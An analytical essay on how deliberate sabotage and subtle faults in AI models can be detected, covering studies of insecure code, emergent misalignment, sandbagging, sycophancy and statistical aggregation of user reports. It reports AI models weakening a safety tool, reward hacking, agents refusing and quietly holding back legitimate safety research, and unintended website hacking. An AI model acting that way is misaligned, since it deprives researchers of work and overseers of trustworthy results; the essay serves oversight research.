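If a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself, almost anyone who reads the conversation will see that something has gone wrong. Bad work by an AI agent is harder to recognise, even for professional reviewers, because software, accounts and research code nearly always contain some mistakes. A flaw that an agent added on purpose would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

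Sabotage means making work worse on purpose while it appears sound. An AI agent can do this without feelings or awareness, as long as it could have done the job properly and produced the worse version because it was worse. If an agent builds an online shop and leaves out the check on who may open customers' records, sabotage is only one possible cause.

| Cause | Why the check is missing | Where similar flaws should appear |
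|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent overlooked it or couldn't write it | In any job of similar difficulty |
| Cheating to pass a test | The agent wrote only what the tests reward | Wherever the tests are weak |
| Unintended tendency | Training left the agent with worse habits in some contexts | In jobs that mention certain subjects or clients |
| Sabotage | The agent left it out to do harm or serve some aim | Wherever a flaw serves that aim |

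Cheating is deliberate, like sabotage, but a cheating agent aims for a good score and would include the check if it needed the check to pass a test. A reviewer of the shop's code would find the same missing check whatever the cause. To identify the cause, she would have to see what the agent did for other clients, and she normally can't.

### One slip per reviewer

Suppose 20 firms ask the same agent to compare bids from two suppliers, Acme and Brown, and each comparison contains one slip. In one the agent forgets a discount, and in another it counts a delivery charge twice. A reviewer who catches her firm's slip sees a plausible mistake and corrects it. But 17 of the 20 slips favour Acme. If a slip were equally likely to favour either supplier, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be about 1 in 390.

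That points to a cause, though not necessarily sabotage. Acme may write clearer bids, which the agent misreads less often. An auditor could swap the two names and run the comparisons again. If the slips still favour whichever bid carries Acme's name, the agent is responding to the name. If they favour the same documents as before, the wording is more likely the cause. Even a response to the name could be a habit learned from training data full of praise for Acme.

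Sorting the jobs by client or by subject might reveal other patterns, but an auditor who tries enough ways of sorting them will eventually find a pattern due to chance.

### Insecure code for politically sensitive clients

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) measures how security flaws in a model's code vary with the subjects mentioned in its instructions. The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of its instructions, most of which mentioned a client or place irrelevant to the task. They ran every combination five times, producing 250 programs per version.

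When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the programs had severe vulnerabilities. When the instructions included no such detail, 19% had security vulnerabilities. By the usual sample-size formula, a tester would need about 410 programs per group to detect a gap that wide.

CrowdStrike had fewer than that for any one version. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Alone, that would be statistically significant, but 120 comparisons would produce three or four gaps at least that large by chance, counting both directions. CrowdStrike also chose this version as its example, so 27.2% may overstate the true rate. The broader pattern is more convincing because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and anyone would have expected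 a Chinese model to behave oddly on those subjects.

Another AI model graded the programs. In a sample of 85, it agreed with a human expert 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. Grading mistakes that affect all programs equally would make the measured gap too small. But if the grader itself reacted to political words in the code, it could have made the gap too large.

An operator in Tibet could learn very little from its own program. If it finds a severe flaw, there is about a 30% chance that mentioning Tibet caused it (8.2 divided by 27.2), assuming the mention only ever adds flaws. The operator also has no comparison group, because all its requests come from Tibet. A refusal would be much easier to notice. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and CrowdStrike saw in its intermediate reasoning that it often drew up a detailed plan first.

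In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every attempt had severe vulnerabilities. One site looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. The websites it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. Without the football sites for comparison, a reviewer might have concluded that the model was simply bad at building websites.

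None of this proves that the gap was deliberate. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the gap and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain words with bad things, and that those associations affected the code it writes. In that case the gap would be unintended, but the people who received the code would be just as exposed to hackers.

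### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic's researchers have studied how a model could come to sabotage work without anyone training it to. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming exercises from Anthropic's own training in which those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims.

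In one experiment, researchers asked a model to help write a safety research tool for detecting cheating by AI models. In 12% of attempts, it tried to make the tool less effective. At that rate, someone who gave it ten such jobs would have a 28% chance of encountering no attempted sabotage, and would then probably consider the model reliable.

Standard safety training, which uses ordinary chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not in all its work as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises worked better. It still cheated, but it mostly didn't develop the other misbehaviour. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to think of itself as a rule-breaker. Anthropic has since adopted this method in the parts of its training where it considers the risk highest.

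MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% isn't an estimate for any model that Anthropic has released. The experimental model may not have had a settled purpose either. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 notes that the experimental model's bad behaviour was inconsistent across settings, and describes it as a general propensity to misbehave rather than the pursuit of one hidden goal. An auditor looking for a single beneficiary across all the model's work might therefore have found none.

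### How Anthropic and its reviewers rate the risk

Anthropic has published several assessments of the chance that its own models will commit sabotage with catastrophic results. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from the models then in use to be "very low, but not fully negligible" (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating.

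These ratings cover both more and less than the word "sabotage" suggests. They concern cases where a model with extensive access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, acts in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. A deliberate flaw in an online shop wouldn't count. But the February definition includes a model that distorts safety research "inadvertently". The August 2026 report excludes honest mistakes, according to a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

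METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Its main concern was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in the rating if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

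In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low" and raised the rating mainly because it had become less certain. So the change doesn't mean the company had caught a model sabotaging its work.

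Outside scrutiny of that rating was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

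Automation can make sabotage easier to miss because people see less of the work. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that harmful sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them.

### Many small acts and one dramatic act

Anthropic's reports list eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, two of which concern safety research. In "targeted" sabotage, a model corrupts a particular piece of work, for example by falsifying the result of a decisive test. In "diffuse sandbagging", a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. No single task matters much, but the combined effect slows the research or weakens its conclusions.

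Falsified results and diffuse sandbagging need separate assessments because catching one act has a different value in each case. Suppose people and monitors have a 5% chance of recognising any one attempt to falsify a result, and a model makes 50 attempts. They have about a 92% chance of recognising at least one, which may be enough to start an investigation. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses this kind of argument for several threats, but treats diffuse sandbagging under a separate claim.

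One weak piece of work is almost no evidence of sabotage, because good researchers also have ideas that fail. Suppose 30% of an agent's experiments succeed when it does its best and 27% succeed when it holds back. Detecting that gap would take about 3,500 experiments of each kind. An AI company with thousands of agents might run that many, but it would also need a comparison group of equally difficult experiments in which it had no reason to suspect the agent of holding back. Research projects differ so much that it may not find one.

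*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives three reasons for thinking that diffuse sandbagging is unlikely to end in catastrophe. A moderate slowdown does no critical harm, people would notice a severe one, and the company's researchers remain closely involved and sceptical of what models produce. The first reason seems the most doubtful to me as a general rule, since slower safety research could matter a good deal if work on more capable models continued at full speed.

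The same report describes a case that tests these reasons. In a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic had several Claude agents look for training data that seems harmless but makes a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook, and an automated system scored their results. One agent objected to the task, although it recognised the work as legitimate research. It stopped looking for new techniques, only polished old ones, and recorded this decision in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

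The agents held back on purpose, and this did not show in the scores. But they had explained why where any researcher could look, so this was closer to an unread refusal than to sabotage. The case partly supports Anthropic, since a person did notice the slowdown. It also suggests that researchers who watch scores can miss a change in the work, and an agent that left no explanation would have been harder to catch.

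Mowshowitz expects people to catch conscious sandbagging eventually, but he is less confident that they will catch work that suffers because a model lacks motivation. He thinks this already happens to some extent, but doubts the effect is large enough to be a serious problem yet.

### How much does the lack of cases prove?

The evidence of deliberate sabotage in ordinary use is thin. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code probably had an unintended cause, and the model that weakened a safety tool came from an experiment designed to encourage cheating. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described agents that covertly changed code in high-stakes simulations. Such simulations can show that a model is capable of sabotage, but not how often sabotage happens in ordinary use.

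Some evidence also counts against hidden sabotage. Anthropic argues that its earlier models have been used so widely that a consistent harmful goal would probably have produced warning signs. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the misbehaviour was usually neither subtle nor consistent, and models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that monitoring of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two outputs per million and no sandbagging.

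The more likely someone was to notice sabotage, the more reassuring it is that nobody has found any. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model commits sabotage. If she had a 90% chance of catching it, finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 1%, but if she had only a 10% chance, her estimate should fall only to about 9%. Months of public use without an incident are therefore good evidence against frequent, dramatic sabotage but weak evidence against small reductions in quality that nobody has measured.

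Companies may not notice even dramatic behaviour. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of old records. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle go months without doing anything people might notice, but considers it very unlikely that current models would do so without earlier failures that gave a warning.

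A client's insecure software needs repair whether or not the agent meant harm, and a provider can act on a measured gap before anyone has explained it. Intent matters more when deciding what else to check. If the cause is an unintended tendency linked to certain subjects, the provider can start with other jobs that mention those subjects. If the cause is sabotage, the agent's work on unrelated subjects is also suspect, including any help it gave with the investigation.

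## How did the documented cases come to light?

Deliberate sabotage in ordinary use is hard to document, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of four unintended faults from 2025 and 2026. The companies explained what went wrong, what their tests had shown beforehand and how they found the cause.

### GPT-4o's flattery

The update that made GPT-4o flatter people went out to a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not report how many answers were affected.

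OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the new model's release. The model generally did well on prepared tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the good results. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before release measured it.

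Some of those numbers came from comparing groups of users, the usual way to look for a statistical failure. But the trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings and how people used the model, and flattery tends to raise ratings. OpenAI had also added such ratings as a reward when training the update, so the trial partly tested whether the model did what its training had encouraged. A larger trial would have measured the same approval more precisely, and would probably have made OpenAI more confident about releasing the update.

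### Claude's server faults

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long documents. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

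Two more faults began around 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was a bug in software for Google's chips that sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. Users described different symptoms depending on which fault they had encountered, and the decline looked at first like normal variation. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably get the same server for the follow-up. Two programmers could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports, one having had trouble all afternoon and the other having seen nothing wrong.

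Anthropic's regular tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*. Privacy rules that limited which conversations engineers could read also slowed the investigation.

Invented failure rates help show why the routing fault was so hard to find. Suppose 5% of correctly routed requests get a wrong answer, compared with 15% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.08%, and an auditor would need about 1.2 million answers from before the fault and as many from after it to detect the change. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6%, and about 3,300 answers from each period are enough. If she sorted the answers by the type of server that produced them, she would need only about 140 from each type, but nobody does that without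 some reason to suspect the servers.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes:

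- **Less reasoning.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of effort that the model puts into reasoning, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
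- **A word limit.** On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and to keep most final answers under 100 words. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic didn't say how many people or answers the changes affected. It had announced the lower effort setting in the program, and its tests had shown a slight loss of ability, so its mistake was underestimating how much users would mind. The memory bug is a better example of a hidden fault. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

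Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual grumbling. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied nothing was wrong, and that some users felt "gaslit". One engineer said people had made him start questioning the quality of his own work. A user who gets a bad program can't easily tell whether the tool, the task or his own instructions are to blame, so a confident denial may stop him complaining. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and warned that novice programmers wouldn't catch the flaws.

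Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the word limit. During its investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. In one test, the word limit lowered performance by 3%. If that means solving 67% of tasks instead of 70%, a user would need to try about 3,750 tasks with each version to detect the difference. Anthropic found the drop within four days because complaints about the earlier changes had already started an investigation. Without those complaints, such a small drop might have lasted much longer.

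Anthropic credited the discovery of these problems to users who sent feedback through the program or posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce.

### One developer's 6,852 sessions

At least one user collected enough data to look for a pattern without Anthropic's help. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), benvanik had Claude analyse 6,852 files from the developer's own Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits the published audit to Stella Laurenzo. The model read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

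The files contain 234,760 separate actions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the developer's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The early period is also a weak baseline. Based on the analysis's percentages, it contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period, and reads per edit were already falling during it. A filter that caught the model trying to stop work too early was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the developer had built the filter in response to that behaviour.

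InfoQ finds that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified. The dates match less well. Reads per edit had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort setting. The memory bug overlapped only the last week of the data, and the word limit came after the data ended.

The analysis itself attributed the drop to a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, but users did not start getting that setting until 5 March, also after most of the drop. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting affected only the display. He instead blamed the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which let the model decide how long to reason, and the lower effort setting in March. His explanation fits the dates better, though Anthropic's later account doesn't list the February launch among its mistakes.

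The logs are good evidence that the tool behaved differently for one heavy user, but weak evidence of why. The developer could count what the model did before and after a date, while Anthropic knew what it had changed then and could test each change separately.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar with them, and the company began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company didn't say how often either word appeared, and the increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

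Staff and users noticed even more of these creatures in GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again and found that a personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then took answers the model had produced during training and compared those containing creature words with others to the same tasks. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training material.

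OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, about four months after the first count, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI had to instruct that model not to mention the creatures in Codex, the company's programming tool. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists the forbidden creatures, which include raccoons and pigeons.

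### What people noticed and what the counts added

In each of the four cases, someone suspected a problem before the company had measured it. This counts against the strong claim that users notice nothing when a failure is spread over many answers. An individual programmer can't measure a small fall in quality, but among thousands, a few may have a bad enough week to complain, and a researcher may remember an odd word.

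Users mostly noticed symptoms and couldn't tell how common the problem was or what had caused it. The companies found out by grouping answers by factors that users couldn't see or had no reason to compare, such as which server had answered or which personality setting other people had chosen. GPT-4o's flattery needed the least analysis of this kind, because a user could show it with a single conversation.

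Apart from one exception, the faults that were hardest to recognise in a single answer also lasted longest:

| Fault | What a user might see in one answer | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Excessive praise | 5 days |
| Stray characters (Claude, 2025) | Thai or Chinese in an English answer | 8 days |
| Dropped words (Claude, 2025) | An odd word, or nothing unusual | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
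| Lost reasoning (Claude Code) | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Wrong servers (Claude, 2025) | A somewhat worse answer | 30 days |
| Less reasoning (Claude Code) | A somewhat worse answer | 34 days |
| Goblins | A whimsical comparison | About 4 months from the first count |
| Word limit (Claude Code) | A slightly worse answer | 4 days |

The word limit is the exception, and Anthropic was already investigating when it introduced that fault. Eight faults are too few to establish a rule. Some were also harder to fix than others, and some were less urgent, such as OpenAI's problem with goblins.

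The people who complained were also probably a small minority of those affected. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users may have noticed the failure and left without mentioning it. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original answers with ones from newer models, there were far fewer failures, but users would still have given no sign of most of those that remained. This last finding is less certain because no real users reacted to the new answers.

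### The faults that never become known cases

All four cases involved something annoying or odd. If the Nerdy reward had favoured a slightly more optimistic tone instead of goblins, the habit could have spread through the same training. A researcher probably wouldn't have asked colleagues to count it, though, so we can't tell from the known cases how many faults went unnoticed.

A fault becomes a known case only if someone notices it, reports it, traces its cause and publishes the result. Suppose a conspicuous fault has an 80% chance of passing each step, and a subtle one has a 20% chance. If there were 1,000 faults of each kind, about 410 conspicuous ones would become public, but only one or two subtle ones. A person who studied the public cases would conclude that almost all faults are conspicuous, even though the two kinds are equally common.

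Larger collections of cases don't solve this problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which favour sudden, dramatic events over slow, widespread ones. Some databases also define incidents in ways that exclude slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two databases that both define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be "sudden", so gradual persuasion is unlikely to qualify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists subtle persuasion among the harms it probably undercounts for this reason.

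Even for a dramatic harm, the number of database entries is a poor measure of how often it happens. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that those twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because some entries covered many people at once. One such entry came from a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

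*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on the social network X about AI systems that seemed to pursue hidden aims. The paper acknowledges that these posts come mainly from technically skilled people who saw something striking and were free to share it. The true rate of such behavior is almost certainly higher, but nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal data.

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by choosing what to measure before anyone complains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did so by querying AI services every hour and checking whether the probabilities a model gave to possible next words had shifted from one day to the next. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across seven providers. A shift shows that the service has changed but not that its answers have got worse, so some of the 37 may have been harmless or even improvements.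 When the researchers asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, what had happened, both said they couldn't share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

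## Can reports from many users be added up into evidence?

A woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage can complain, but her complaint doesn't show whether the bank refuses people like her too often. Someone who collects thousands of complaints still has to allow for the people who never complained. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by comparing each group's share of the reports about a system with its share of the people who use it. If women under 35 make up 20% of a bank's applicants but send 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

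That could mean that the bank treats them worse, or just that they complain more readily. The factor is the product of the two:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate among all users. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group sends per case of harm, divided by the average number. If a group is over-represented by at least a factor *β*, and its relative reporting is at most *b*, then

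relative risk ≥ *β* / *b*.

If no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per case of harm, the young women's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so they suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

Nobody can work out *b* from the reports alone, so someone has to estimate or assume it. If the young women might be sending 1.75 times as many reports per case of harm, the calculation no longer shows that they suffer more harm than average. The method also detects harm only when it affects some groups more than others. If a model flattered all its users equally and they complained equally often, every group's share of the reports would stay the same.

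### Testing after every report

The sample-size formula for audits assumes that the auditor decides in advance how many answers to collect and then tests once. Someone who runs a reporting system wants to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence allows, so she will test repeatedly, and each test adds to the risk of a false alarm. If she runs an ordinary test with a false alarm rate of 5% at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If she keeps testing forever, she is certain to get one.

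One of Dai and colleagues' methods works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the administrator wants to know whether it sends more than 20% of reports, which is twice its share. She starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that each new report will come from the group. Her money grows by 40% when a report does and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, she breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If it sends fewer, she loses money on average.

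A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1 in 10 chance of turning $1 into $10, however long she plays. The administrator can therefore check the balance after every report and raise the alarm when it reaches $10, and the overall false alarm rate will be at most 10%.

If the group really sends 40% of the reports, she will typically reach 10 dollars after about 32 reports. To watch 29 groups at once with the same overall false alarm rate, she has to wait until one of 29 separate bets reaches 290 dollars, which takes about 80 reports. Watching all 29 groups therefore takes only about two and a half times as many reports as watching one, which is useful when nobody knows in advance who is being harmed. The real method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

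### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied their method to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health workers. They sorted people by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. With a required factor of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, two days before regulators authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

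For mortgages they had no complaints to replay, so they simulated some, using data on about 183,000 applicants to three large American lenders in 2019. The harm they looked for was a refusal despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about reporting: that every refused applicant reports, that those with the healthiest finances are the most likely to report, and that those with the worst finances are the most likely to.

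| Test | Required over-representation | Reports before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis | 2 | 61 |
| Myocarditis | 3 | 80 |
| Mortgages | 1.2 | 403 to 638 |
| Mortgages | 1.8 | 4,629 to 16,425 |

The mortgage figures are averages over repeated simulations, and the ranges cover the three assumptions. They show that allowing for over-reporting greatly increases the number of reports needed. An administrator looking for a relative risk of 1.2 can require a factor of 1.2 if she believes that no group over-reports. If she thinks a group might over-report by half, she has to require 1.8 (because 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2), which takes 11 to 26 times as many reports. If one in a hundred of the 183,000 applicants reported a refusal, she would have about 1,800 reports for the year, enough for the first test but not the second.

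Even an allowance of a half would have been too small for some groups. When every refused applicant reported, one group's relative reporting was 2.3, and under the third assumption the highest figure was 2.7. The groups the betting test picked out first still had true relative risks of 1.65 or more on average, so the method worked better than its guarantee. But Dai and colleagues could check this only because they had data on every application, and anyone with that data wouldn't need the reports.

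Young men would be over-represented in the vaccine result to some extent even if the vaccine had no effect, because they get myocarditis more often than most people. An alarm like this is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish the cause.

### What a reporting system needs

Jessica Dai, the lead author of that paper, has since worked with others on a broader proposal called aggregated individual reporting, first published in 2025 and revised in June 2026. Under this proposal, the reports must concern one named system, such as ChatGPT or a particular bank's lending software. They come from a known population of people the system affects, so that an analyst can work out what share of that population each group makes up. Whoever runs the scheme must be prepared to act on the combined result. For example, OpenAI could withdraw a model, or a hospital could warn its doctors about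 a product's typical mistakes. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Catalogues of AI incidents are much larger but meet none of these conditions. The OECD's monitor contains over 17,000 incidents from the news, and the AI Incident Database contains over 1,600 reports (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things*). The entries concern many different systems, and nobody knows how many times those systems worked properly, so the totals can't be used to calculate a failure rate. One entry records that the New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software. That is worth knowing, but it concerns a decision by the police, not how often the software picks out the wrong person.

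Reports about named companies can also be wasted if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. The vaccine system, by contrast, exists to find side effects that people report unusually often.

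A software company can handle complaints one at a time too. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes feedback on Hyperscribe, a program that writes up doctors' appointments. Doctors sent 107 comments in about three months, and the company linked each to a record of its investigation. One comment led engineers to change the program's instructions so that it distinguished past from current medication orders. Another revealed that one patient's information had gotten mixed in with another's. A single report like that is reason enough to investigate without waiting for more.

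Many existing forms don't collect what an analyst would need to combine reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53, and only three channels let people report anonymously. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the person had accessed it. Longpre and colleagues built a form that produces one standard report and can send it to several organisations. This saves people time, and the threshold game suggests that saving even a little could bring in many more reports. But the reports still don't show how many people used the system without a problem.

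### What drug regulators learned about voluntary reports

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades. A doctor or patient who suspects a side effect can report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff evaluate individual reports, as Ball and Markatou describe. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues call such systems passive because the regulator waits for others to report what happened. They recommend a passive system for AI, partly because it can detect severe failures that are too rare or too dependent on circumstances to appear in tests before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours a reporting system for AI and cites the one for vaccines as an example.

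Voluntary reports work best when the harm is unusual enough to make someone suspicious. Suppose a million people take a new drug and it causes 50 cases of a kind of liver failure that normally affects one person in a million. Even if doctors report only one case in ten, five reports of such a rare illness will attract attention.

Now suppose the drug also raises the number of heart attacks in that million from 10,000 a year to 11,000. It harms 20 times as many people this way, but heart attacks are common, and a doctor who treats one has no particular reason to blame the drug. If doctors report one heart attack in a hundred, the regulator gets 110 reports instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance.

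If everyone under-reported to the same extent, the evidence would just take longer to build up. Uneven reporting is worse because it can point to the wrong problem. This happened with doctors at a large American hospital system who used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed their written feedback. The 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments but commented on only 467 (0.93%). One doctor sent 151 of the comments, nearly a third, while 415 sent none.

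About a sixth of the safety comments were about sleep medicine. The researchers attribute this to one sleep specialist who wrote a great many comments, so it isn't evidence that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. An analyst who assumed that no specialty reports more than 1.25 times as often as average would have mistaken it for such evidence.

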